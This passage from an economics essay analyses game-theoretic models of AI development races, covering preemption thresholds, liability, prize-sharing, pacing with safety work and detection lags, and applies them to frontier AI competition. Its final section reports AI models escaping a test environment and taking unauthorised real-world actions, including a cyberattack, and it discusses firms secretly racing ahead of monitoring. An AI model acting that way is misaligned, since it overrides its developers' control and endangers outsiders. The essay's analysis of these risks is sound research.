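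Kitch rejects this kind of test for individual patents because it would be expensive to administer and would make the most valuable rights uncertain. That objection is weaker for a proposed agreement, because a regulator can examine it before anyone invests in reliance on it.

The same formula applies to investments that harm outsiders, with s negative. If the first plant does 0.2 of harm for every 1 it earns, it is socially best for the firms to wait until X = 10, which is longer than even a single owner would wait.

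## AI race models in which one deployment endangers everyone

A shared catastrophe harms every competitor, whoever caused it, whereas the harm from the new plant in the last example fell on outsiders. Some researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could cause such a catastrophe. If one developer deployed AGI too early and lost control of it, a rival that had waited would suffer just as much. Researchers disagree about whether this shared risk gives developers a reason to wait or makes waiting pointless.

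### Trading safety for speed

In the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its safety level once, and timing plays no role. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

Suppose capability can affect the score as much as safety can, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If each of two teams learns its own capability, their risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster, two teams that don't know any capabilities take every precaution.

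*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The article also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

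*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds learning by waiting. Two states acquire knowledge of a technology at random. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has mastered the technology can deploy it safely and win.

If two equally advanced states both wait, each has an even chance of losing. A state that deploys the weaker version early may avoid losing, but it risks a disaster. Suppose early deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of settling the contest one way or another. Both states then wait if losing is at most a fifth as bad as a disaster, provided that the powerful version is too risky for either to deploy. Waiting is therefore easier to sustain when a disaster would be worse. The states' perfect patience also makes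 them more willing to wait.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, when the risk of using the most powerful version falls below about 17%, both states start using it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. They also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If losing would be very bad, a trailing state that could still win may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and become more careful if it catches up.

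### Why the size of the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. Two developers can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value. Otherwise, each developer suffers a loss of C. Once one has deployed, leading and following are worth

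L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)C, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds the preemption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds the break-even threshold:

(I + (1 − π)C) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100. The thresholds are then 1.1 and 12.2. If AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each developer would rather lead.

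| Loss to each developer in a catastrophe (C) | Developers race once V exceeds | Leader breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 | 223.3 |

The first row is the earlier winner-takes-all race, in which competition brings investment forward to the break-even point. In the other rows, the developers still race at the same point, although deploying there now has a negative expected value. This resembles the earlier example in which two established firms adopt a technology that makes both poorer, because neither can preserve the status quo alone.

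Tan uses the last column as the benchmark for society. This benchmark counts only the two developers' losses, so it is too low if a catastrophe would also harm the rest of the world.

Tan correctly concludes that the suicide region widens as C grows, but the proof contains a sign error. Tan subtracts the break-even threshold from the preemption threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as C grows. The width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, which grows with C.

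The probability of the loss still affects the preemption threshold somewhat, although its size cancels out. If AGI were only 50% likely to be safe, the threshold would rise from 1.1 to 2, because an AGI that fails earns its developer nothing.

### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

The loss no longer cancels if a developer believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

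C × (own probability of safety − rival's probability of safety)

Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. With C = 100, the premium is 10. The developer would then deploy even a worthless AGI, because it expects to lose 11 by deploying and 20 if its rival deploys instead. A difference of one percentage point between the two probabilities is enough to reduce the preemption threshold to zero.

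A larger potential catastrophe now speeds up the race, and the developers most worried about safety have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified their companies' pace this way.

Under the same formula, a developer that knows it is less safe has a reason to let its rival lead. If its own AGI were 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 90%, it would not want to lead until V reached 13.8. The danger comes from each developer believing that it is the safer one, so a safety test that both trusted could remove much of the pressure.

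### If the rival would also wait

Tan's comparison of leading with following assumes that if one developer does not deploy, the other will. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and each gets zero. The table shows one developer's expected payoff when AGI is worth 5 and C is 100. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of leading.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
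| **Deploy** | −6.5 | −8.25 |

A developer should deploy if its rival is about to deploy, but hold back if its rival will hold back. Mutual restraint is therefore also an equilibrium, and a much better one for both. This holds throughout the suicide region, because deploying alone has a negative expected value there. A larger C, which widens the region, therefore also widens the range in which neither developer gains by breaking a mutual pause.

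C also affects how much developers can distrust each other and still hold back. In the table, a developer should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to deploy. If C is 1,000, that figure rises to 98%. If C is only 10, deploying alone is profitable, so developers will deploy even if they trust each other to hold back.

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of a more destructive war does deter a first strike. In the standoff, Tan gives waiting a payoff of zero because fear of retaliation keeps the peace. For AGI, Tan assumes that if one developer waits, its rival deploys. The two cases are more alike than this contrast suggests, because a developer that deploys a dangerous AGI harms itself even if nobody retaliates.

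Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider both possibilities for the rival. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss from catastrophe. Restraint is stable when this loss is greater than

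(0.5 − x)(A − B)

This is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 11, B is 1 and x is 20%, the gain is 3. When the expected loss is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. When the expected loss is above 3, each prefers restraint if the other is restrained. But if the rival accelerates, Tan's cancellation applies. The country faces the same expected loss either way, so accelerating is better by 3 however large that loss is.

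*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, similarly calculates that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. The payoffs alone do not justify this prediction about the rival. If each developer is racing only because it expects the other to, both could stop once each had good reason to believe the other would stop too.

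This disagreement leads to different predictions about how developers would respond to a serious but survivable AI disaster. Tan expects the disaster to have little effect on the race, because raising C alone does not change the preemption threshold. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the disaster could make restraint stable if it convinced both countries that the expected loss was larger than they had thought.

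The loss may not cancel fully even when the rival is racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their AI safe. A state that pauses may still finish first, especially if it was ahead, and the world then gets the safer system. So if the catastrophe is bad enough, a state may pause even while its rival races. A trailing state may keep racing while the leader pauses, much like the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

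Abraham and colleagues also study countries that repeatedly choose their pace of development and earn profits before AGI arrives. They find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but their condition implies this only if the baseline pace is at least as profitable as faster development in the meantime. If faster development earns more from today's products, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because the extra profits come now and the catastrophe is remote.

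### How the wait ends

A different argument supports Tan's conclusion better than Tan's own. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer as research continues. If AGI is still worth 5, deploying alone breaks even once AGI is about 96% likely to be safe. A developer that let its rival deploy first at that point would expect to lose 3.8, so each would rather deploy slightly earlier, at a small expected loss, which would lead the other to deploy earlier still.

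The developers undercut each other as in the standard preemption race, and C does not stop them. At every step, leading is better than following as long as πV is greater than I. If both developers can foresee the final race and can deploy at any moment, they will deploy immediately, when AGI is only 90% likely to be safe. Each then expects to lose about 8. If they could commit to waiting until AGI was 99% likely to be safe, and then toss a coin for the right to deploy, each would expect to gain about 1.

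The undercutting requires that each developer can aim to deploy just before the other. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, neither state knows when it will master the technology, and the first to master it can win safely. Restraint can last because there is no final date to undercut.

Short binding pauses could also work. Suppose the developers agree not to deploy until the probability of safety has risen by two percentage points, and expect a race as soon as the pause ends. Each would still prefer the pause to deploying now, because the lower risk of catastrophe is worth more to it than a guaranteed lead. When the pause ends, they would accept another for the same reason. With C at 100, each pause must add between 1.7 and 2 percentage points of safety. With C at 1,000, about 0.2 is enough, so a larger catastrophe again makes waiting easier. The calculation ignores interest and assumes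 that nobody can break the pause.

Tan's thresholds also leave out the option value of waiting. Tan models V as a random walk, but neither threshold depends on its volatility or growth rate, and Tan leaves pricing the option to future research. The break-even threshold is therefore the ordinary NPV rule with the expected loss from catastrophe added to the cost. At the rates used throughout, with β = 2 and a fixed 90% probability of safety, a lone developer would wait until AGI was worth 24.4, twice the break-even value of 12.2. The developer would have a further reason to wait if waiting also made AGI safer. Competition therefore destroys more value than the width of the suicide region suggests.

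### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One remedy is to make the leader bear an extra private cost if its AGI is unsafe. When the winner takes everything, a liability of P raises the preemption threshold to

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

P has to be 2C, or 200 in the example, to delay deployment until the two developers together break even. Tan acknowledges that no developer could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help. A liability of 50 would raise the threshold from 1.1 to 6.7. Tan also argues that the rule is more practical for disasters that people survive.

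The required sum may be smaller than Tan calculates. Because nobody could collect payment after an extinction, Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But Tan's formula includes P only when the AGI fails, which happens 10% of the time. If developers always lose the deposit when they deploy without a certificate, a deposit of 20 is enough to raise the threshold to 23.3.

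The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute part of the profits from AGI. The follower's share must be at least

S* = (1 − π)C / (I + 2(1 − π)C)

In the example, this is 47.6%. Smaller shares help much less. A share of 25% raises the preemption threshold only to 2.2, and 40% raises it to 5.6. If C were 10, a share of one third would be enough. Tan suggests setting the share above S* as a precaution, because the benefits of AGI can be postponed but a catastrophe cannot be undone. Above 50%, however, each developer would prefer to follow, and the race would become a war of attrition.

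Prize-sharing is also hard to reconcile with Tan's reason for setting S close to zero, which is that the first developer of AGI would dominate its rival militarily, politically and economically. A winner that powerful could refuse to share. If courts or governments could still force it to share, the loser's position would not be as bad as Tan assumes, and the race would be less intense to begin with.

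## AI race models in which developers can stop or slow down

Tan's developers choose only whether to deploy, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their choice because each expects its rival to deploy anyway. In two 2026 papers, Drew Fudenberg (who proved the rent equalization result with Tirole) and Andrew Koh study when developers that are already racing would stop or slow down. In both papers, a shared catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, including those from technology they have already built, so even a firm that cares only about money has something to lose.

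### How far firms go when each can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same constant speed until they stop. Stopping is final, because a firm that disbanded its teams would find it very costly to start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, or yearly rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it persists until both firms have stopped.

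A firm that continues for another moment raises all its later profits by a small percentage but runs a small risk of losing them all. If its rival stood still, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeded the risk.

The gain depends on how far the rival has got. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress increases the prize it competes for at a rate of 30% a year, and a firm one year ahead of its rival gets 73% of the prize instead of half. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% a year.

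| Assumption about the rival | Firm stops after | Hazard then | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm always gets half | 1.0 years | 0.30 | 22% |
| Rival never left the starting line | 1.9 years | 0.43 | 44% |
| Rival is frozen at the firm's current level | 3.5 years | 0.80 | 78% |

The first row shows how far the technology advances without a contest over shares. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with such a contest, in every equilibrium the technology advances at least as far as the level in the second row and no further than the level in the third.

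The second row gives the stopping point of what they call a monopolist, a firm whose rival has made no progress. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist does.

The third row shows when a firm stops if it assumes its rival has stopped advancing. During the race this assumption is wrong, and it makes further progress look more profitable than it is. But it becomes true for the other firm as soon as one firm stops. After 3.5 years, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and do best to stop too. Each firm then wants to end the race and can do so by stopping.

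Below the ceiling, each firm would gain by continuing a little longer than the other, so they either stop there at different times or stop together at the ceiling. In this example, both stopping at the ceiling is an equilibrium, so some restraint survives competition, but it comes very late.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling holds only if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next add a detection lag of random length.

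Let p be the rate at which a year of a firm's own progress raises its profit, and q the rate at which a year of its rival's progress lowers it. In their example, p is 0.5, q is 0.25, the interest rate r is 10% and the hazard is constant at 1 per year, so racing firms meet disaster after a year on average. Because the hazard is greater than p, firms that could see each other would stop immediately. The table gives a firm's value per unit of its current yearly profit.

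| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + hazard − p + q) | 1.18 |
| One stops, the other never does | 1/(r + hazard + q) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices. If the rival takes a year to notice on average, stopping first is worth 4.7, far more than racing forever. Stopping first is worse than racing only if the average lag exceeds (hazard − p + q)/(rp), which is 15 years here. Beyond that, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. The limit is so long because the stakes in this example are extreme.

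With a shorter lag, both firms stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. If the average lag is one year and the rival has just stopped, a firm that keeps racing until it finds out about the stop gets 6.9, compared with 4.7 for stopping first. The result is a war of attrition, like the one between oil companies with neighbouring leases.

This war is short if each firm quickly learns that the other has stopped. The firm that stops second gains only the advantage it builds up during the detection lag, while the harm to both firms from each extra day of joint racing is the same however short the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most of the same order as the lag.

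### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a rival that thought the danger was exaggerated would behave the same way.

Two rational firms can still avoid ruin in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows, or both can stop at an expected moment without waiting for proof. Either way, a firm that stops loses 0.44 (the difference between 1.18 and 0.74) if its rival turns out to be crazy.

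When both firms are supposed to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. If the average lag is two years and the rival did stop, a firm's payoff is 5.5 if it checks first and 10 if it stops on time. Checking first lowers the firm's payoff by 4.5 if the rival is rational and raises it by 0.44 if the rival is crazy. A firm should therefore stop on time only if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44 to 4.5, a probability of about 9%. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, gives this minimum probability for other lags, and the minimum for stopping first.

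| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52.3% | 5.2% |

Here trust means the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational. Fudenberg and Koh divide it into three zones:

- **Low trust**, below both minimums: in every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster strikes.
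- **Medium trust**, enough to stop together but not to stop first: rational firms may stop at once or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
- **High trust**, enough to stop first: two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With a six-month lag and trust of 50%, the chance is below 1% in every equilibrium.

Faster detection can make things worse unless it is fast enough. Suppose trust is 8.3%, or odds of 0.09. With a four-year lag, rational firms can stop together. Once the lag falls below about 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof than stop without it. Neither then stops, and every equilibrium ends in ruin, so a monitoring scheme that cut the lag from four years to one would do harm. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the lag drops below about seven months, because the first firm to stop then gets its reward soon enough.

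The required trust is low in this example because disaster is so close. If the hazard were 0.55, barely above p, a firm facing a one-year lag would need at least 30% trust to stop first, instead of 11%. Even the fastest monitoring can't replace trust entirely. In the original example, a firm with trust below 4.7% will never stop first.

### If firms can restart, or the danger remains

These results assume that a firm cannot restart once it stops. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer applies if it can. Threats to resume could then sustain a race beyond the ceiling, but they could also keep both firms below it.

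They also consider a risk that remains after everyone stops, as it would if existing systems were dangerous. A firm then bears the current hazard whether or not it stops, so only the prospect of a higher hazard can deter it. A severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

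### Pacing instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each of two firms choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it as often as it likes. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1 and which the firms cannot influence. Both firms face a hazard only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety work, and the hazard may grow with the distance between them. If the firms pause, the danger remains until safety work catches up.

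Two firms that are level with each other and with safety work can pace, by both moving at speed g. Their profits then grow at g(p − q) with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at p − q, which is faster by (1 − g)(p − q), but they face the hazard. Both therefore prefer pacing only if the hazard is at least

(1 − g)(p − q)

If the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Below this first cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that races is sure to get at least what it would get if both raced, because its rival cannot go any faster.

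A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. If the firm is slightly ahead and paces for a while, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up, but its profits grow more slowly, by (1 − g)p. The term q drops out because the rival's progress hurts the firm equally in both cases. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than

(1 − g)p

Above this cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

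The table uses p = 2, q = 1 and g = 0.5, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the paper's interest rate of 3 per period. If interest were 10% a year, a period would last 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 per period would be 3% a year. Values are per unit of a firm's current profit. In the column for slowing alone, a firm that is 0.1 ahead of its rival paces until the rival catches up, and then both race.

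| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | One slows alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.361 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

### Why slowing alone fails when pacing together would work

In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. It gains a short period of safety but gives up its lead, and the race resumes anyway. If two level firms pace together, each gets 0.4, but a firm cannot bring this about just by slowing down.

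If the rival also slowed down once it had caught up, the leader's decision would be worth 0.370 instead of 0.3396. The leader should therefore try slowing down if there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. A failed attempt reduces the leader's value by only 1.5%, because the leader can speed up again. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is final, a firm that stops when its rival never does loses 37% of what it would get by racing.

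The firms do not need to remember broken promises to sustain the pacing equilibrium, because a breach shows up in their capabilities, much as overbuilding shows up in firms' capacities in Steg's model of expanding firms. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader waits for it if safety work is close enough, and two firms that are level with safety work pace together. A harsher rule, under which both firms race forever after any breach, does not extend the range in which pacing can last. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is never above the second cutoff, permanent pacing is possible only if it is at least as good as racing, with or without such punishments.

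Firms can also get too far ahead of safety work to be willing to pause. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 and two firms are level with each other but already ahead of safety work. They will pause to let it catch up only if that takes no more than about 0.12 periods, or just under four years if interest is 10% a year. If it would take longer, the profit they would forgo and the danger they would face while waiting outweigh the benefit of reaching safety, so they race forever.

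### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies can use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed detection lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profit, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm could therefore race secretly for the whole lag. By the time its rival responded, the first firm would be ahead by (1 − g) times the lag, and it would keep this lead because both firms would then move at full speed.

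Pacing survives only if the lag before a rival notices is short enough that this secret race is worth no more than pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest such lag is about 0.61 periods, or 18 years on the scale above. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09 periods, or less than three years, and at the first cutoff it is zero. Above the second cutoff, pacing survives any lag because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never noticed, so monitoring matters most when the danger is moderate, between the two cutoffs.

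The assumption that only deployed systems are dangerous probably makes these limits too strict. If a system could also cause a disaster inside the company, a firm that raced secretly would face the danger before it earned any profit.

Faster detection always helps in this model because it speeds up the response to a breach and neither firm doubts that the other is rational. It does not always help in *Racing to Ruin*, where the detection lag delays the reward for stopping and a firm that doubts its rival's rationality may hold out for proof that the rival has stopped. Neither paper combines adjustable speed with such doubts, so faster detection might still do harm in a race with both.

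### Faster safety work and more patient firms

If safety work advances faster, firms give up less by pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing at all times would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can backfire by making states more willing to use a dangerous technology. The result here is the opposite because it involves a different kind of progress, which raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger.

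But even very fast safety work does not always end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is almost 1, because racing firms then pull ahead of safety work so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm cares more about the higher risks that come later. If the hazard is constant, the interest rate does not affect the cutoffs.

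### Two firms, a known danger and only profits at stake

Both models have two firms. The argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, but the results on pacing do not cover the case where a third firm keeps racing while the other two slow down.

The firms also know the hazard and agree on it. If one believed it was 0.4 and the other believed it was 0.9, the first would prefer racing to pacing, and the second would then do best to race as well. Disagreement about the hazard can therefore prevent pacing even if both firms are rational and each can see everything the other does.

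In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe costs each firm only its own future profits. With a hazard of 0.3, both firms would rather race than pace, even though racing forever makes a catastrophe certain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

### How pacing compares with joint waiting

Pacing resembles joint waiting in ordinary option games because existing profits give both firms a reason to hold back. But a firm that can adjust its speed risks less by trusting its rival. Slowing down is worthwhile here even if the rival has only a 17% chance of cooperating, whereas in the earlier example of joint waiting, a 2% chance that the rival was about to invest was enough to make a firm invest first.

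Firms can also continue pacing indefinitely, so unlike Tan's developers, they have no final date to undercut.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the irreversible step is stopping, so firms hesitate to stop, much as a firm in an ordinary option game hesitates to invest.

Neither paper includes the option value of waiting. The firms know from the start how dangerous each level of technology is and, in the second paper, how fast safety work will advance, so they learn nothing about the danger by waiting and slow down only to survive. If developing more slowly also let them learn how dangerous the next systems would be, they would have another reason to hold back, which the cutoffs don't account for.

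## How well frontier AI competition fits these models

Each model of an AI race has one irreversible step, such as deploying AGI or disbanding a research team, but real developers take many steps and can undo some of them. They build or rent data centres, train AI models, test and use them internally, and sell access to them through an interface. Some also publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

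| Step | What the developer can still do | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Use the chips for another model, or rent them out | Most of the construction cost |
| Training a model | Leave it unreleased | The computing time |
| Selling access | Restrict or withdraw access | What rivals have learned from it |
| Publishing weights | Nothing | Any of the copies |
| Losing control of a system | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps everything |

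The money spent on a data centre is mostly sunk, but it doesn't commit the owner to racing. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A developer with more demand than it can serve can cancel a training run and use the chips for customers. This would work less well if every developer cancelled at once, because they would all have chips to spare. Similarly, a steel company can't sell its plant when demand for steel falls, because other steel companies have spare capacity too.

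Developers can also slow down and speed up again. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Within six weeks, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and was testing a successor. The model in *Racing to Ruin* describes such pauses badly because a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model fits better because it lets firms change speed as often as they like.

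A developer that offers a model through an interface can release it partially or in stages. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But the developers in Tan's model deploy once and completely, which is closer to publishing weights.

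The point of no return may also come before deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer could therefore lose control of a system before its rivals know it exists. *Racing to Ruin* fits this case better, because in its model the danger comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone deploys it.

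### How long leads last

A lead can open quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's Mythos Preview using an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that Anthropic moved about half a year ahead of its own earlier trend in two months.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, find that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At this pace, the models of a developer six months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's can. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions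 behind METR's trend and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

But at this pace, a rival can catch up quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the new model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Even so, a rival that had just matched Opus 4.5 would have been clearly behind again within weeks, and one that skipped a generation could make up the difference with its next release.

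The best models with published weights are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. This is more a judgement about how much time safety needs than a measurement of the lead. Still, leads of months are temporary head starts, which only postpone preemption.

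Revenue does seem to go to the leader, at least for a while. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd doubts that this growth could last, because Anthropic could not get enough computing power to serve so many customers. Such a shortage makes the race less intense, because customers whom the leader cannot serve are likely to go to its rivals, so the follower earns more than it would if the leader could expand freely.

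On present evidence, the frontier AI market is far from winner-takes-all, since several developers sell successful products. In such a market, the value of waiting should shrink but not disappear.

### If AI research makes a lead permanent

That could change if AI systems start to do most of the work of building their successors. The developer with the best model would then also make the fastest research progress, and its lead might grow until nobody could catch up.

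*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* presents the results of eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's main measure suggests that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

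These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't show that it is advancing faster than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Faster research may also run into limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress will then keep accelerating on its own. He argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, even though a doubling of speed has already ruled out the most pessimistic versions of that objection.

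The prospect of a permanent lead can affect developers even if they aren't sure it will happen. In the running two-firm example, suppose the leader takes the whole market permanently with some probability, and otherwise shares it equally once the follower has invested. Neither firm knows which will happen until both have invested.

| Chance that the lead is permanent | First firm invests at | One firm's value, as a share of an exclusive right |
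|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.33 | 25% |
| 20% | 4.65 | 16% |
| 50% | 4.21 | 6% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0% |

An even chance destroys three quarters of what a firm would otherwise have kept. Tan's winner-takes-all assumption therefore fits today's AI market poorly, though it may be reasonably close to what some developers fear.

Faster research also makes pacing harder, unless safety work speeds up too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms are willing to slow down only once the hazard reaches a threshold proportional to the gap between full speed and the speed of safety work. Suppose safety work advances at half a firm's top speed. If the firm's top speed then doubles and safety work stays the same, the gap triples, and so does the threshold.

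As a rough example, suppose that a year of a developer's own progress at the old pace doubles its profits, and a year of its rival's progress cuts them by 30%. Developers who care only about profit would then prefer pacing together to racing if racing carried more than about a 15% chance of disaster each year. A developer would slow down alone if the chance were above about 29%. At the doubled speed, these thresholds rise to 40% and 65%. They apply only to a period of very rapid growth, because profits can't grow this fast forever. The chance of disaster would probably rise too if capabilities ran further ahead of safety work, which would make slowing down more attractive.

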